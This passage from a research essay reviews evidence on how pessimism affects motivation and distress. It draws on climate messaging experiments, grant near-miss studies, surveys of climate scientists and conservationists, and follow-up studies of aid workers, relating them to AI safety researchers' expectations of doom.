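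Good news can also reduce motivation. After global carbon emissions stopped growing in 2014, *A cautionary note about messages of hope* (Hornsey and Fielding, 2016) examined whether news of progress would motivate people. In the main experiment, 431 people read an optimistic, pessimistic or neutral account of efforts to reduce emissions. Those who read the optimistic version felt less distressed, less at risk and less motivated to help than those who read the pessimistic one. The optimistic version also did not strengthen people's sense of efficacy.

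Morris and colleagues (2020) varied only the ending of a climate appeal. Pessimistic endings made readers see more risk, but also strengthened their belief that their own actions could make a difference. This suggests that a bleak forecast is compatible with a sense of efficacy. However, neither of these papers provides much evidence about sustained work, since feeling motivated after reading a paragraph is different from spending a year on a difficult problem.

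Alarming messages seem to work worst on people who doubt the danger. In the 63-country study, the gloomy message reduced support for climate policies among people who started with low to moderate belief in climate change. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows* describes earlier experiments at Berkeley in which dire warnings led people who see the world as fair and stable to discount the evidence. This is a problem for persuading the public, but AI safety researchers already accept that the danger is real.

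That difference makes all of these results hard to apply. In the expectancy-value model, a gloomy climate message may lower expectancy and raise value, since it makes the problem look both harder and more serious. News of progress may do the reverse. The effect on motivation then depends on which belief changes more, which will vary with what people believed beforehand. Bad news can't make a safety researcher care much more if she already thinks that everyone's life is at stake, so it may only lower her estimate of the odds of success.

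More recent work has not settled the matter. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (2025) compared many strategies and found that some motivated people, but telling them about their own carbon footprints did not. Perhaps knowing how much you contribute to a problem doesn't motivate you unless you also think changing your behaviour would matter. Conservationists have argued about hope and fear for years with even less evidence. *Neither hope nor fear* points out that papers recommending optimism or pessimism in conservation substantially outnumber those that test either.

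### Hope at long odds and people beyond help

The climate experiments make little distinction between hope and optimism. The psychologists Simon Bury, Michael Wenzel and Lydia Woodyatt argue that the two differ when a good outcome is possible but improbable. Optimism depends on the odds and fades as they get worse, while hope depends more on how much someone wants the outcome and can last as long as it seems possible at all. If they are right, a researcher who puts the chance of success at 5% can be thoroughly pessimistic and still hopeful, and a questionnaire that measures only her expectations would miss her hope.

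Hope of this kind would help explain why people keep working when success is unlikely. But a survey answer about hope is no better evidence of how hard someone works than a survey answer about optimism.

Even successful work can feel less worthwhile when the remaining problem is large. In a series of experiments reported in *Pseudoinefficacy* (Västfjäll, Slovic and Mayorga, 2015), people got less of a warm glow from helping children whose lives were in danger because they felt bad about other children they could not help. The researchers call this non-rational, because being unable to help some children does not make it less valuable to save others.

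Saving children one by one is among the clearest examples of a graded outcome, because every child saved is a complete success. Yet people felt worse about saving some children when they thought about those who were not saved. A safety researcher who fixes one kind of deception in one model has a much less tangible success, and the unsolved part of the problem could still kill her. If she reacts the same way, a smaller, more achievable goal may not protect her morale unless she can also stop comparing it with the whole problem.

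But the warm glow is only one reason to help, and it probably matters more to someone deciding whether to give to charity than to someone with a salary, colleagues and a deadline. Doctors continue to treat patients after others have died, but a donation experiment can't settle whether researchers can likewise keep working when they expect the overall effort to fail.

### Scientists who narrowly missed a grant

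Laboratory tasks differ greatly from scientific careers. The best evidence on careers comes from a natural experiment, in which circumstances outside the researchers' control sort similar people into groups almost at random. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) studied junior scientists who applied to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 1990 and 2005 for an R01, a major research grant worth an average of $1.3 million over five years. It compared applicants who scored just below the funding threshold with those who scored just above it. Before the decision, the two groups were indistinguishable on everything the researchers measured.

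Some researchers who narrowly missed funding left the NIH system despite years of training. In the following year, the proportion still active in the system was 11.2% lower among near-missers than among narrow winners. Wang and colleagues estimate that one near miss led to a 12.6% chance of disappearing from the system permanently over the next ten years.

Those who stayed published about as many papers as the narrow winners, despite each receiving $0.27 million less from the NIH in the first five years. In that period, 16.1% of their papers were among the most cited 5% in their field and year, compared with 13.3% of the winners' papers. Their papers also averaged 18.8% more citations than the winners' in the first five years and 11% more in the next five.

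The near-missers may have done better because failure taught them something or made them try harder. Or failure may have driven out the weaker researchers, which would raise the group's average even if nobody improved. Wang and colleagues tested this second explanation by removing narrow winners from the comparison until both groups had lost the same proportion of people. To make the test strict, they removed the winners who had published many papers but few highly cited ones, which raised the average of those left. The near-missers were still ahead, so the researchers concluded that selection could explain only part of the gap.

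Matching the number of people who leave does not fully solve the problem, because different kinds of people may leave each group. In a hypothetical example, there are 100 winners and 100 near-missers. Half of each group are strong researchers, with 20% of their papers highly cited, and half are weak, with 10%. Twenty winners leave for reasons unrelated to ability, so the rest still average 15%. Thirty near-missers leave, all weak, and the remaining 70 average 17.1%. Removing ten more weak winners to equalise the losses raises the winners' average only to 15.7%. The near-missers still look better, although no one here has learned anything from failure.

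Wang and colleagues used a stricter test than this, and the example doesn't prove them wrong. They also found that the near-missers and winners who remained had similar records before the decision. But that comparison would miss people who chose whether to continue based on what happened afterwards.

A much larger replication suggests that this is what happened. Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025), in *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, studied 14 funding programmes run by six funders in Europe and North America. They found the same advantage for applicants who had failed earlier, but it was not consistent across funders or methods of analysis, and it did not extend to applicants further from the threshold. They attribute the advantage to selection in who reapplies. Research on Research Institute's *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in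 science* explains that people who miss out on funding are more likely to reapply if their research goes well in the meantime, so those who do reapply are unusually successful.

Wang and colleagues partly address this, as they got the same result when they followed everyone still publishing rather than everyone still applying for grants. But people who carry on publishing are also a selected group. The replication is a good reason not to rely on the idea that failure makes scientists better, and the strongest attempts to isolate cause in the original study gave estimates that were only just statistically significant.

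The evidence that early failure does harm is stronger. Traag and colleagues found that early winners were more likely to win funding again, a pattern known as the Matthew effect. It held across funders and methods, and well beyond the funding threshold. According to Science|Business, their data covered more than 100,000 applications, and 26% of people who won early-career funding also won later funding, compared with 15% of those who had failed, though some of that gap must reflect differences in ability.

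The gap between people with almost identical scores is harder to dismiss. Williams, in *Study: Winning an Early-Career Research Grant Begets More Funding*, describes an earlier study in which applicants just below the threshold for an important award went on to win half as much grant money over eight years as those just above it, partly because they applied for less. Some may have lost confidence, while others may have lacked the money for the work needed for a good application. Either way, people who might have succeeded stopped trying, much as the theoretical model of self-fulfilling pessimism would predict.

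The grant studies and the Waldo experiment both suggest that a setback or a discouraging forecast has a clearer effect on whether people keep trying than on the quality of their work. If that is also true of AI safety, the most pessimistic researchers still in the field may do work as good as anyone's, and the loss from pessimism would mostly be papers that other people never wrote because they left.

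### From short experiments to years of belief

None of the experiments comes close to reproducing the experience of holding a high p(doom). The Waldo volunteers earned 75 cents for a survey that took 19 minutes on average, and the climate interventions were meant to take no more than five. A belief held for years could do more damage, because it affects many decisions, or less, because people get used to it. A short experiment can't show which is true.

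Safety researchers also differ from the volunteers, most of whom were members of the public. Researchers chose their field, often knowing that the odds were poor, and the people most discouraged by bad odds may never have joined or may already have left. Those who remain could be unusually resistant to discouragement. Even among ordinary volunteers, reactions to failure seem to depend on background. Tenney and colleagues mention an experiment in which early failure motivated Japanese participants more than early success did, but this was not true of North Americans.

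Each study also changed a somewhat different belief. The Waldo volunteers were told that they were bad at the task, and the scientists learned that reviewers had ranked their proposals just too low. Both are judgments of a person's own work, unlike p(doom). The climate messages are closer to p(doom) in this respect, but the only measure of effort in that research was a few pages of number-searching.

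The experiments also leave out half of the theory. Each measured whether people tried, how long they kept going or how well they did, but none let people choose between a safe approach and a riskier one with a better chance of reaching a distant threshold. They therefore can't show whether pessimism makes researchers take bigger risks.

Researchers could test this more directly by showing randomly chosen members of the field different but equally credible forecasts, then following their hours, project choices and resignations for a year. The test would be weak for people who have spent a decade forming their own estimates, since one more forecast might not change their minds. We would probably learn most about newcomers, whose expectations are still easy to change.

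## Surveys of climate scientists and conservationists

Climate scientists and conservationists have faced poor odds of success for much longer than any experiment lasts. Most survey respondents expect their field to miss its main goals, and many report distress. But conservationists who are more pessimistic about nature are only slightly more distressed than their colleagues. Working conditions and satisfaction with their own contribution seem to matter much more.

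### How much warming climate scientists expect

The 2015 Paris agreement aims to limit global warming to well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels, and preferably to 1.5°C. Three surveys asked people who had written reports for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, how much warming they expect. The journal Nature ran the first, which is covered in Scientific American's *Top Climate Scientists Are Skeptical That Nations Will Rein in Global Warming* (2021). *Perceptions of carbon dioxide emission reductions and future warming among climate experts* (Wynes, Davis and colleagues, 2024) reports the second. The Guardian ran the third, which the news site Common Dreams (2024) summarised.

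| Survey | When | Replies | Expected warming by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nature | October 2021 | 92 of 233 (39%) | 60% expected at least 3°C |
| Wynes and colleagues | October to December 2022 | 211 of 909 (23%) | 86% expected more than 2°C, with a median of 2.7°C |
| The Guardian | Published May 2024 | 383 of 843 (45%) | 77% expected at least 2.5°C, and almost half at least 3°C |

Many of the same scientists were eligible for all three surveys, so the agreement between the surveys is weaker evidence than agreement between three separate groups would be. Most of the people contacted didn't reply. Wynes and colleagues reweighted the responses to match the gender, continent and specialism of all IPCC authors, which hardly changed the averages, but this would not correct the results if gloomier authors were more willing to take part.

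The median forecast of 2.7°C matches an independent projection, cited by Wynes and colleagues, of warming under existing policies. That projection falls to 2.1°C if countries keep all their pledges. The typical author may doubt that governments will do much more than they are doing now. Some may also think the climate will respond more strongly to emissions than the models predict.

The same authors were more optimistic about when the world will reach net zero carbon dioxide emissions. Their median estimate was 2075, which fits scenarios that limit warming to about 2°C. Wynes and colleagues could not explain the mismatch, but they suggested that people may answer more hopefully when asked about reaching a goal than when asked about damage. These scientists would have looked much less pessimistic if the survey had asked only about net zero.

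Answers differed a little by specialism. Authors who work on ways to cut emissions gave a median 40% chance of reaching 3°C, while those who study the effects of warming gave 60%. Those who work on cutting emissions may know more about promising solutions, or optimists may choose to work on solutions. The groups did not differ clearly on the other three questions.

Wynes and colleagues also asked authors to guess their peers' average answer. Authors who expected more warming thought their peers did too. The correlation between authors' own answers and their guesses was 0.62 for expected warming and 0.72 for the chance of reaching 3°C. This is partly reasonable, since someone who finds the evidence alarming should expect colleagues who have read it to be alarmed too. But it meant that authors with extreme views wrongly thought they were close to the average.

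A very pessimistic scientist could therefore tell students that the whole field has lost hope without realising that many colleagues disagree. AI safety researchers could easily make the same mistake, because their estimates of p(doom) vary widely.

### Distress and reasons for carrying on

More than 60% of the authors in Nature's survey said they experienced anxiety, grief or other distress because of climate change. Just under half said climate change had made them reconsider major decisions, such as where to live or whether to have children. Paola Arias, a climate scientist in Colombia, decided not to have any. Carbon Brief reports that a fifth of the women in the Guardian's survey had decided to have no children or fewer.

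These answers show that the forecasts affect scientists' private lives, but not how often scientists feel distressed or whether the distress disrupts their work. A scientist who occasionally grieves for a coral reef and one who can't get out of bed could both answer yes to Nature's question.

Damian Carrington, the journalist who ran the Guardian's survey, was struck by the "personal anguish" in the replies. Many scientists used words such as "hopeless" and "broken". According to Common Dreams, many of the same scientists were still committed to their research and to speaking out.

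One reason they gave is that partial success is worth having. Henri Waisman, who works at a French policy institute, described regular moments of despair and guilt. He said it helped to remember how much progress there had been since he started in 2005, and that "every tenth of a degree matters a lot". By one estimate, avoiding a tenth of a degree of warming protects 140 million people from extreme temperatures. At that rate, keeping warming to 2.7°C instead of 3°C would protect about 420 million people, though both would miss the Paris target.

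Peter Cox of the University of Exeter similarly said that passing 2°C would not be "game over". This reassurance applies only when outcomes can be more or less bad, so it would not help an AI safety researcher who thinks the only possible outcomes are survival and extinction.

Ruth Cerezo-Mota, a climate modeller in Mexico, said that scientists carry on so that powerful people can never claim they didn't know. She can achieve that even if emissions keep rising. James Dyke, another Exeter scientist, responded to the survey by saying he was angry and "more determined to fight for a better world". Either response could motivate someone who expects to fail at their larger goal.

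The Conversation reports that a few climate scientists have proposed a moratorium on climate research because their warnings have gone largely unheeded. Scientists could change strategy in this way without caring any less about the climate. Others have turned to solar geoengineering, partly because they doubt that emissions will fall fast enough.

The quotations can't show how common each reason is, because journalists choose the most striking things people say. People may also find reasons for carrying on after they have decided to. Scientists who gave up years ago are unlikely to appear on a list of recent IPCC authors.

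### Whether pessimists do more activism or less

Two-thirds of the authors in Nature's survey engaged in climate advocacy, almost all of them through speeches, publications or videos. A quarter said they had joined demonstrations. The pessimists, who expected at least 3°C of warming, made up 60% of respondents. Even if all the more optimistic authors were advocates, about 44% of the pessimists must have been advocates too. So pessimism doesn't stop scientists from campaigning, but these totals don't show whether pessimists campaign more than optimists.

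A much larger survey covered 9,220 researchers from all disciplines in 115 countries. *Going Beyond Research* (Dablander, Sachisthal and colleagues, 2024) reports that climate researchers did considerably more advocacy and activism than other researchers, and *Actions speak louder than words* reports that they took twice as many civic actions on average. The scientists who know the gloomy forecasts best are therefore the most active. But they differ from other scientists in many ways. They may have cared more about the climate before they chose their field, and they probably know more activists, which makes it easier to join in.

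UC San Diego's *Climate Crisis Survey Reveals Scientists’ Willingness to Act* reports that 83% of the researchers were worried about climate change. *How scientists can contribute to the social movements essential to protecting climate* reports that far fewer had acted on it in public, although many said they would be willing to.

| Type of action | Had done it | Willing to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Climate advocacy | 29% | 58% |
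| Legal protest | 23% | 47% |
| Civil disobedience | 10% | 45% |

Hopelessness is a poor explanation for these gaps, since people who think protest is futile would presumably not say they were willing to try it. Researchers more often lacked time or didn't know a group they could join, and some feared losing credibility. *Between Two Worlds* describes a smaller survey of 329 scientists, in which those who thought activism was compatible with being an objective scientist were significantly more likely to take part.

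Dablander and colleagues list a lack of worry and a lack of efficacy beliefs among the barriers to becoming willing to act. This suggests that someone needs to think both that the problem is serious and that action could help, and a pessimist can believe both. However, the survey provides much better evidence about worry than about the expectation that efforts to limit climate change will fail.

Studies of the public have found similar results. Undark's *The Upside of Climate Pessimism* (2024) describes a survey of more than 2,000 American adults in which people distressed about the climate were more likely to have taken collective action or to say they would. Among people who accept that the climate is warming, some kinds of doubt about whether humanity will limit the damage predict more political engagement, but the belief that humans can do nothing about it appears to reduce that engagement.

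Hope is also more closely linked to engagement when it concerns action. *Hopium or empowering hope?*, a meta-analysis, found that hope people felt when thinking about taking action correlated with engagement at 0.40 (about 16% of the variation), compared with 0.13 (less than 2%) for hope about climate change in general. These are correlations, and taking part in a campaign may itself make people more hopeful about action.

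The scientists' survey is especially vulnerable to self-selection. The researchers emailed about 250,000 scientists, and fewer than 4% replied. They acknowledge that people already involved in the issue may have been more likely to respond. If scientists who had taken part in civil disobedience were three times as likely to reply as everyone else, they would make up 10% of respondents but under 4% of the scientists emailed.

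### What conservationists expect for nature

The largest surveys of pessimism in conservation come from one project. Between July 2019 and August 2020, Pienkowski and colleagues asked conservationists around the world about their jobs, their mental health and their hopes for nature. They published two studies from nearly the same group of people, so the second is not an independent check on the first.

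The first study, from 2022, covers 2,341 people familiar with conservation in 144 countries. They rated how likely ten outcomes were over the next decade in the country they knew best. Many expected public support for conservation to grow, but fewer than a quarter thought goals for improving the state of biodiversity would be met. Few were optimistic about even the local goals that mattered most to them.

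Temperament was one of the strongest predictors of how optimistic conservationists were about nature in their country. Those at the 90th percentile of general optimism, as measured by the Life Orientation Test, were 0.25 standard deviations (SD) more optimistic about it than those at the median. In a bell-shaped distribution, 0.25 SD is the distance from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. The difference is modest, but it means that two conservationists could disagree about the future of the same forest partly because one is more optimistic in general.

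Someone with five years in conservation was also 0.33 standard deviations more optimistic about nature than someone with 25. Pienkowski and colleagues suggest this is because long-serving conservationists have seen too many targets missed. The study did not follow the same people over time, so the difference could also be between generations. Pessimists quitting is unlikely to explain the difference, since that would leave the more experienced group more optimistic.

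People who worked in conservation practice or policy were more optimistic than academics, perhaps because they see more local successes while academics see more of the global decline. Optimists may also prefer practical jobs.

Most measures of how nature was actually doing did not predict optimism. The researchers tested five national indicators:

- the extinction risk of the country's species
- the extent of its natural land
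- the area under protection
- spending on conservation
- the quality of government

Only extinction risk made a clear difference to optimism. People who assessed Botswana, where few species are threatened, were 0.37 standard deviations more optimistic than those who assessed New Zealand, where many are.

Conservationists may be relying on evidence that national averages miss. Someone who works on one wetland may know it in detail, and a country can have plenty of forest left but be losing it quickly. Still, the results suggest that a forecast depends partly on who makes it. If the same is true in AI safety, a survey of p(doom) partly measures respondents' temperament and experience.

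Conservationists may also be unusually optimistic people. In 2017, a sample of 171 conservation professionals in the UK averaged 15.2 on the Life Orientation Test, which runs from 0 to 24, while 256 other UK residents averaged 13.5, a gap of about 0.4 SD. However, most of the comparison group came from a survey about gardening, and earlier British samples had averaged 13.9 and 14.7, so the real gap may be smaller.

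Optimists may be more attracted to conservation, or pessimists may leave it early. General optimism did not rise with years in the job, as it probably would if pessimists kept dropping out throughout their careers. Conservationists who were generally optimistic were more hopeful about the future of conservation as a whole, but no more hopeful about saving the cheetah, reversing the decline of British bumblebees or banning plastic microbeads.

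### Pessimism about nature and distress

*Supporting conservationists’ mental health through better working conditions* (Pienkowski, Keane and colleagues, 2023) tests whether pessimism about nature is associated with worse mental health. It uses answers from 2,311 conservation professionals to the Kessler-10, a standard questionnaire that asks how often people experience ten symptoms of distress and gives a total score from 10 to 50. Scores suggested moderate distress in 14.8% of respondents and severe distress in 13.0%.

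That figure does not show that conservation is worse for people than other jobs. Pienkowski told Mongabay, an environmental news site, that "we don’t really have the data" to compare conservationists with the public. The figure is also an unreliable estimate for the profession. There is no complete list of conservationists to sample from, so the researchers recruited through mailing lists, social media and a conference. People with strong feelings may have been more likely to answer, and the sample under-represented rangers and people who don't speak English.

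The more useful results concern which conservationists were distressed. The researchers estimated how distress varied with each factor while holding the others constant. They gave the results in standard deviations so that factors measured on different scales can be compared. The last column of the table roughly converts these to points on the raw distress score, which had a standard deviation of 7 points.

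| Comparison | Difference in distress | Approximate points on the 10–50 scale |
|---|---|---|
| Conservation optimism 1 SD higher | 0.05 SD lower | 0.4 lower |
| General optimism 1 SD higher | 0.29 SD lower | 2.0 lower |
| Effort-reward imbalance 1 SD higher | 0.27 SD higher | 1.9 higher |
| Satisfied with own contribution to conservation, compared with dissatisfied | 0.24 SD lower | 1.7 lower |
| Satisfied with support from friends and family, compared with dissatisfied | 0.25 SD lower | 1.8 lower |
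| Constant time pressure, compared with none | 0.11 SD higher | 0.8 higher |

Pessimism about nature had a real but very small association with distress. If two conservationists were otherwise alike, but one was 2 SD more optimistic about nature than average and the other 2 SD more pessimistic, the pessimist's distress score would be about 1.4 points higher. Those two people would be near opposite extremes of the profession. The difference in distress between people who were satisfied with their own contribution and people who were dissatisfied was slightly larger.

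The effort-reward score is the average rating of a job's demands divided by the average rating of its rewards, so a score above 1 means the demands outweigh the rewards. The average score here was 1.1. The researchers supplemented the standard questions with some about conservation, such as whether the organisation might close within five years.

This comparison matters because a conservation charity can offer longer contracts or reduce workloads, but it can't promise that wildlife will recover. Pienkowski and colleagues conclude that conservationists may be able to thrive at work "even when environmental trends look dire". If AI safety resembles conservation, a secure job might help a distressed researcher more than a lower p(doom) would.

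Satisfaction with one's own contribution resembles efficacy, but someone can make a real difference and still feel that it isn't enough. Other evidence makes the link plausible. Many of the same conservationists wrote that they focused on their own contributions to stay motivated while nature declined. Pienkowski and colleagues also cite a study of climate experts, some of whom coped the same way, while others relied on social support or avoided stressful situations.

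Career length also suggests that pessimism about nature and personal distress are largely separate. People with longer careers were more pessimistic about nature in the 2022 study but less distressed in the 2023 study, where those with 5 years in conservation scored 0.19 SD higher for distress than those with 15. Age and job security probably explain some of this difference, and distressed people may have left the field early. But if pessimism about nature were a major cause of distress, we would expect people with the longest careers to be the most distressed.

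### Why the weak link may be misleading

The study measured everyone once, so it cannot show what caused the distress. Depressed people may judge the future of nature, their jobs and their own achievements more harshly. This especially affects the results on general optimism and satisfaction with one's contribution, because low mood could easily change both. Low mood could also make the link between distress and conservation optimism look stronger than it is.

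For working conditions, there is better evidence that the problem comes before the distress. Pienkowski and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of eight studies that followed 84,963 employees in various jobs. People with a higher effort-reward imbalance were more likely to have poor mental health later. Something else could still explain both, but the order of events is consistent with bad working conditions causing distress.

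There is also reason to think the 0.05 SD figure is too low. Pessimism about nature could distress conservationists by making their own work feel pointless. Any such distress would count towards the effort-reward result instead, because the analysis held the effort-reward score constant and that score includes satisfaction with one's contribution. Adjusting for temperament does not seem to explain why the link was so weak, since the researchers found broadly similar results when they repeated the analysis without adjusting for general optimism.

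A bigger problem is that surveys of current staff miss the people who left. For example, 100 pessimists and 100 optimists might join a conservation organisation, and 40 of the pessimists might become distressed compared with 25 of the optimists. If half of the distressed pessimists quit and everyone else stays, 20 of the remaining 80 pessimists are distressed, which is 25%, the same as among the optimists. A survey of current staff would find no link between pessimism and distress, even though pessimism had driven out 20 people.

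The weak link between pessimism and distress is good evidence that conservationists can be very pessimistic about conservation's prospects without being more distressed than their colleagues. It is much weaker evidence that pessimism harms nobody who enters the profession, since no one knows how many conservationists leave because they are pessimistic.

The finding also may not apply to AI safety researchers who think that failure would kill them, because a conservationist who expects to miss biodiversity goals can still plan for retirement.

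### Hope, useful action and output

Optimism could affect what people do even if it does little to change how they feel. Dean and Wilson (2023), in *Relationships between hope, optimism, and conservation engagement*, asked a representative sample of 4,285 Australians what they could do to help the Great Barrier Reef. Some named actions against climate change, the main threat to the reef, while others named ways to cut plastic waste, which are popular but do not address that threat.

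Dean and Wilson measured general optimism and practical hope, which consists of knowing different ways to reach one's goals. The hope discussed earlier depends instead on how much someone wants an outcome. People with more practical hope had 1.44 times the odds of naming a climate action and 1.22 times the odds of naming one on plastic. If 30% of less hopeful people could name a climate action, for example, about 38% of more hopeful people could.

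The hopeful people were also more likely to say they would take climate action, while optimism was linked only to naming actions on plastic. Neither trait made people take the threats to the reef less seriously, and those with more practical hope tended to see them as more serious. So knowing what to do seems more useful than expecting things to go well, at least for choosing actions that address the main problem.

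These were members of the public, whose options are mostly simple and well known. An AI safety researcher can't look up which research agenda addresses the main threat, because experts disagree about which one does. Doing a useful action well is also much harder than naming it.

None of these surveys measured how much good work anyone produced. Advocacy is a poor proxy for this, because demonstrations take time away from research. Distress may reduce output, but it is not a measure of it. Pienkowski and colleagues cite an estimate that poor mental health cost British employers £33 billion to £42 billion in 2016, and link such costs to absence, staff turnover and people working while unwell.

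The conservation results suggest that pessimism would do little harm to productivity through distress alone. If a 1 SD rise in distress reduced someone's output by 20%, then 1 SD more pessimism about nature would reduce output by only about 1% through distress, compared with about 5% for 1 SD more effort-reward imbalance. Both figures assume that the links are causal.

Pessimism might do more damage in ways these surveys would miss. Vik Mohan, a doctor and conservation leader, told Mongabay that burnout in conservation often looks like "people giving up, just very quietly giving up". Someone who has stopped trying may no longer feel very distressed. Pessimism can also discourage people from entering the field. Jessie Panazzolo, who founded a support group for conservationists, described a student who changed subjects after hearing a prominent conservationist tell an audience that there was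 no use starting a career in conservation.

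## Studies that followed aid workers over time

The conservation surveys could not show whether pessimism or distress came first. That question is easier to study in humanitarian aid workers, because many leave for a few months and then come home. Two research teams questioned aid workers before they left and again afterwards. Most stayed healthy, a minority got worse, and ordinary working conditions seemed to matter more than traumatic events. But neither team asked workers whether they expected their work to succeed.

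### What a second questionnaire adds

Some aid workers who are depressed when they return may have been depressed before they left. If researchers also survey workers before departure, they can distinguish these people from those who became depressed during the posting. They can also compare each worker with her own past, so lasting differences between people, such as upbringing, can't by themselves explain a change.

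Repeated questionnaires can also show whether a belief came before a change in health, though something else might still have caused both. For example, a healthy worker might doubt that she can cope because she knows her posting is unusually dangerous, and the danger might then make her ill.

### Aid workers before and after a posting

*Psychological Distress, Depression, Anxiety, and Burnout among International Humanitarian Aid Workers* (Lopes Cardozo, Crawford and colleagues, 2012) followed staff from 19 organisations who were leaving for postings of three to twelve months. Before departure, 212 people answered a questionnaire; 169 answered after the posting, and 154 three to six months later.

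The number of aid workers with symptoms of depression rose from 22 (10.4%) before departure to 33 (19.5%) on return, and was 31 (20.1%) at the last questionnaire. Anxiety rose from 12 people (about 6%) to 20 (11.8%), but this increase did not last. Emotional exhaustion also rose and stayed high, while detachment from the people they were helping rose and then fell back. Five people met all three criteria for burnout before they left, and that number did not change significantly.

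Dropout can't account for the rise in depression. Even if none of the 58 people missing at the end were depressed, the number of cases would still have risen from 22 to 31 among the original 212. A more serious weakness is that the study didn't follow similar people who stayed at home. The participating organisations may also have been better employers than most, since 21 of the 40 eligible ones declined to take part.

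Chronic stress was one of the clearest predictors of poor health. The measure included heavy workloads, poor housing, security worries and lack of recognition. Each extra point raised the odds of both depression on return and emotional exhaustion by 11%, so someone who scored ten points higher than a colleague had nearly three times the odds of either. Each extra point of social support lowered the odds of depression by 11%. People with a history of mental illness had about four times the odds of anxiety.

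Workers could describe the stress of a posting only once it had begun, and a depressed person may remember the stress as worse than it was. So even this study doesn't fully establish that the stress came before the depression.

Motivation was the study's closest measure to expected success. Each additional point of motivation was associated with 7% lower odds of workers feeling that they accomplished little. In simpler comparisons, less motivated workers also had more depression and exhaustion on return, but motivation did not remain in the final statistical models for either. Because motivation depends on how much people value the goal as well as on whether they expect to succeed, we can't tell from these results whether pessimism played any part.

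Workers who had better experiences with their organisation were slightly more likely to feel that they accomplished little, and those who rated their organisation more highly were more likely to be anxious. Lopes Cardozo and colleagues suggest that people who think well of their employer may blame themselves when things go wrong.

### Who stayed well in a larger group

In her review of earlier research in *From Stress to Strength*, Martinmäki (2024) cited no other study that had followed aid workers over time. She and her colleagues followed 609 international staff of the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, questioning them in the two weeks before departure, within four weeks of their return and about two months after that. The response rate fell from 98% to 82% and then 61%.

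For each measure, the team used a statistical method to group people whose scores changed in similar ways. The same person could therefore be in a group that stayed free of anxiety and in another that became exhausted.

| Measure | Stayed well | Got worse | Poor or middling throughout | Started poorly and improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-traumatic stress symptoms | 82% | 7% | 7% | 5% |
| Emotional exhaustion | 77% | 6% | 17% | – |
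| Engagement with work | 86% | 4% | 9% | – |
| Anxiety | 76% | 11% | – | 14% |
| Depression | 73% | 15% | 12% | – |

People whose exhaustion had increased partly recovered after they came home. Those whose depression, post-traumatic stress or engagement had worsened kept getting worse. Rest may therefore help more with exhaustion than with lost interest in the work, at least over two months.

Martinmäki also found that the usual cut-off scores greatly overestimate how many aid workers have depression or an anxiety disorder, so changes over time are more informative than the percentages at any one point, including those that Lopes Cardozo and colleagues reported.

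Before the aid workers left, the team measured three things that might protect them. The first was sense of coherence, a general feeling that life is understandable, manageable and meaningful. The second was coping self-efficacy, which is confidence in one's ability to handle potentially traumatic events. The third was how much support the aid workers felt they had from family, friends and others close to them.

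| Each extra point before departure | Odds of getting worse | Odds of poor or middling scores throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Sense of coherence (scale of 13–91) | 4–7% lower on all five measures | 9–17% lower |
| Coping self-efficacy (7–49) | No clear link | 8–17% lower |
| Social support (1–7) | 36% lower, for depression only | 27–39% lower |

A point means something different on each scale, so the rows can't be compared directly. Ten extra points of coherence would lower the odds of getting worse by a third to a half.

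The figures for people who got worse are more useful, because people with persistently poor scores were already struggling when they first answered, and that may have weakened their confidence. Coping self-efficacy was strongly linked to being unwell at the start but did not clearly predict who would deteriorate. It also differs from the kind of efficacy that matters most for p(doom), because someone can feel able to cope with a war zone and still doubt that the aid is helping.

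Sense of coherence was a better predictor, but it doesn't measure expected success either. An aid worker might find her work meaningful while expecting the war to continue. The researchers also analysed only the total score, so the result doesn't show how much the sense of meaning contributed to it. The people who became more depressed already had more symptoms before departure than those who stayed well, so their low coherence may have been an early sign of illness.

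Each extra month of a posting also raised the odds of worsening depression by 16%, so six more months would more than double them. In related work on the same staff, Martinmäki and her colleagues found that traumatic events had a surprisingly limited effect, and that chronic stress and problems with other people, such as harassment, were more important.

### Effort, reward and exhaustion

Jachens, Houdmont and Thomas, in *Effort–reward imbalance and burnout among humanitarian aid workers*, studied working conditions in more detail, but surveyed people only once. They received answers from 1,980 employees of a large international aid organisation, 22% of those invited. About 32% of respondents had high emotional exhaustion, 10% had high detachment and 43% had a low sense of accomplishment.

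The researchers divided people into thirds by effort-reward imbalance. Among women, the odds of high exhaustion were 12.6 times as high in the most imbalanced third as in the least imbalanced third, after adjusting for age, location and other background factors. Among men, they were 18.3 times as high. Adjusting for trauma symptoms too reduced these figures to 6.1 and 9.9. If 10% of the least imbalanced women had high exhaustion, for example, the figure of 6.1 would imply that about 40% of the most imbalanced women did.

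They also analysed effort and reward separately. The effort questions concerned time pressure, heavy workloads and growing demands.

| Comparison, after all adjustments | Odds of high exhaustion, women | Odds of high exhaustion, men |
|---|---|---|
| High effort compared with low | 4.2 times | 7.5 times |
| Low reward compared with high | 2.7 times | 4.1 times |

These effects are large, but they may partly reflect reverse causation, since an exhausted person is likely to find the same workload more demanding. The survey may also have missed the most exhausted staff, who could have been on sick leave or too busy to reply.

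After all adjustments, neither effort nor reward had a clear link with a low sense of accomplishment, which is one part of burnout. An organisation could therefore reduce exhaustion by cutting workloads and still have many staff who feel they achieve little.

### Moral distress and the feeling of futility

Researchers have studied futility less than two related experiences, moral distress and moral injury. *Triggers and factors associated with moral distress and moral injury* describes moral distress as the unease of a professional who knows the right thing to do but cannot do it. Moral injury is the lasting harm that can follow when people commit, fail to prevent or witness acts that violate their deepest moral beliefs, or when someone they trusted betrays them.

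Neither is the same as expecting to fail. A nurse may be unable to give a treatment she is sure would work, and an aid worker may expect a relief effort to fail but have a clear conscience about her part in it.

For *Morally injurious events among aid workers* (2023), Dewar, Paradis and Brillon surveyed 243 aid workers who had completed eight assignments on average. Of these, 81% reported at least one potentially morally injurious event; 75% were troubled by other people's wrongdoing, 27% by betrayal and 23% by their own actions. Workers with higher scores for these events tended to have more post-traumatic stress (correlation 0.37) and depression (0.26), but also more personal growth after adversity (0.22).

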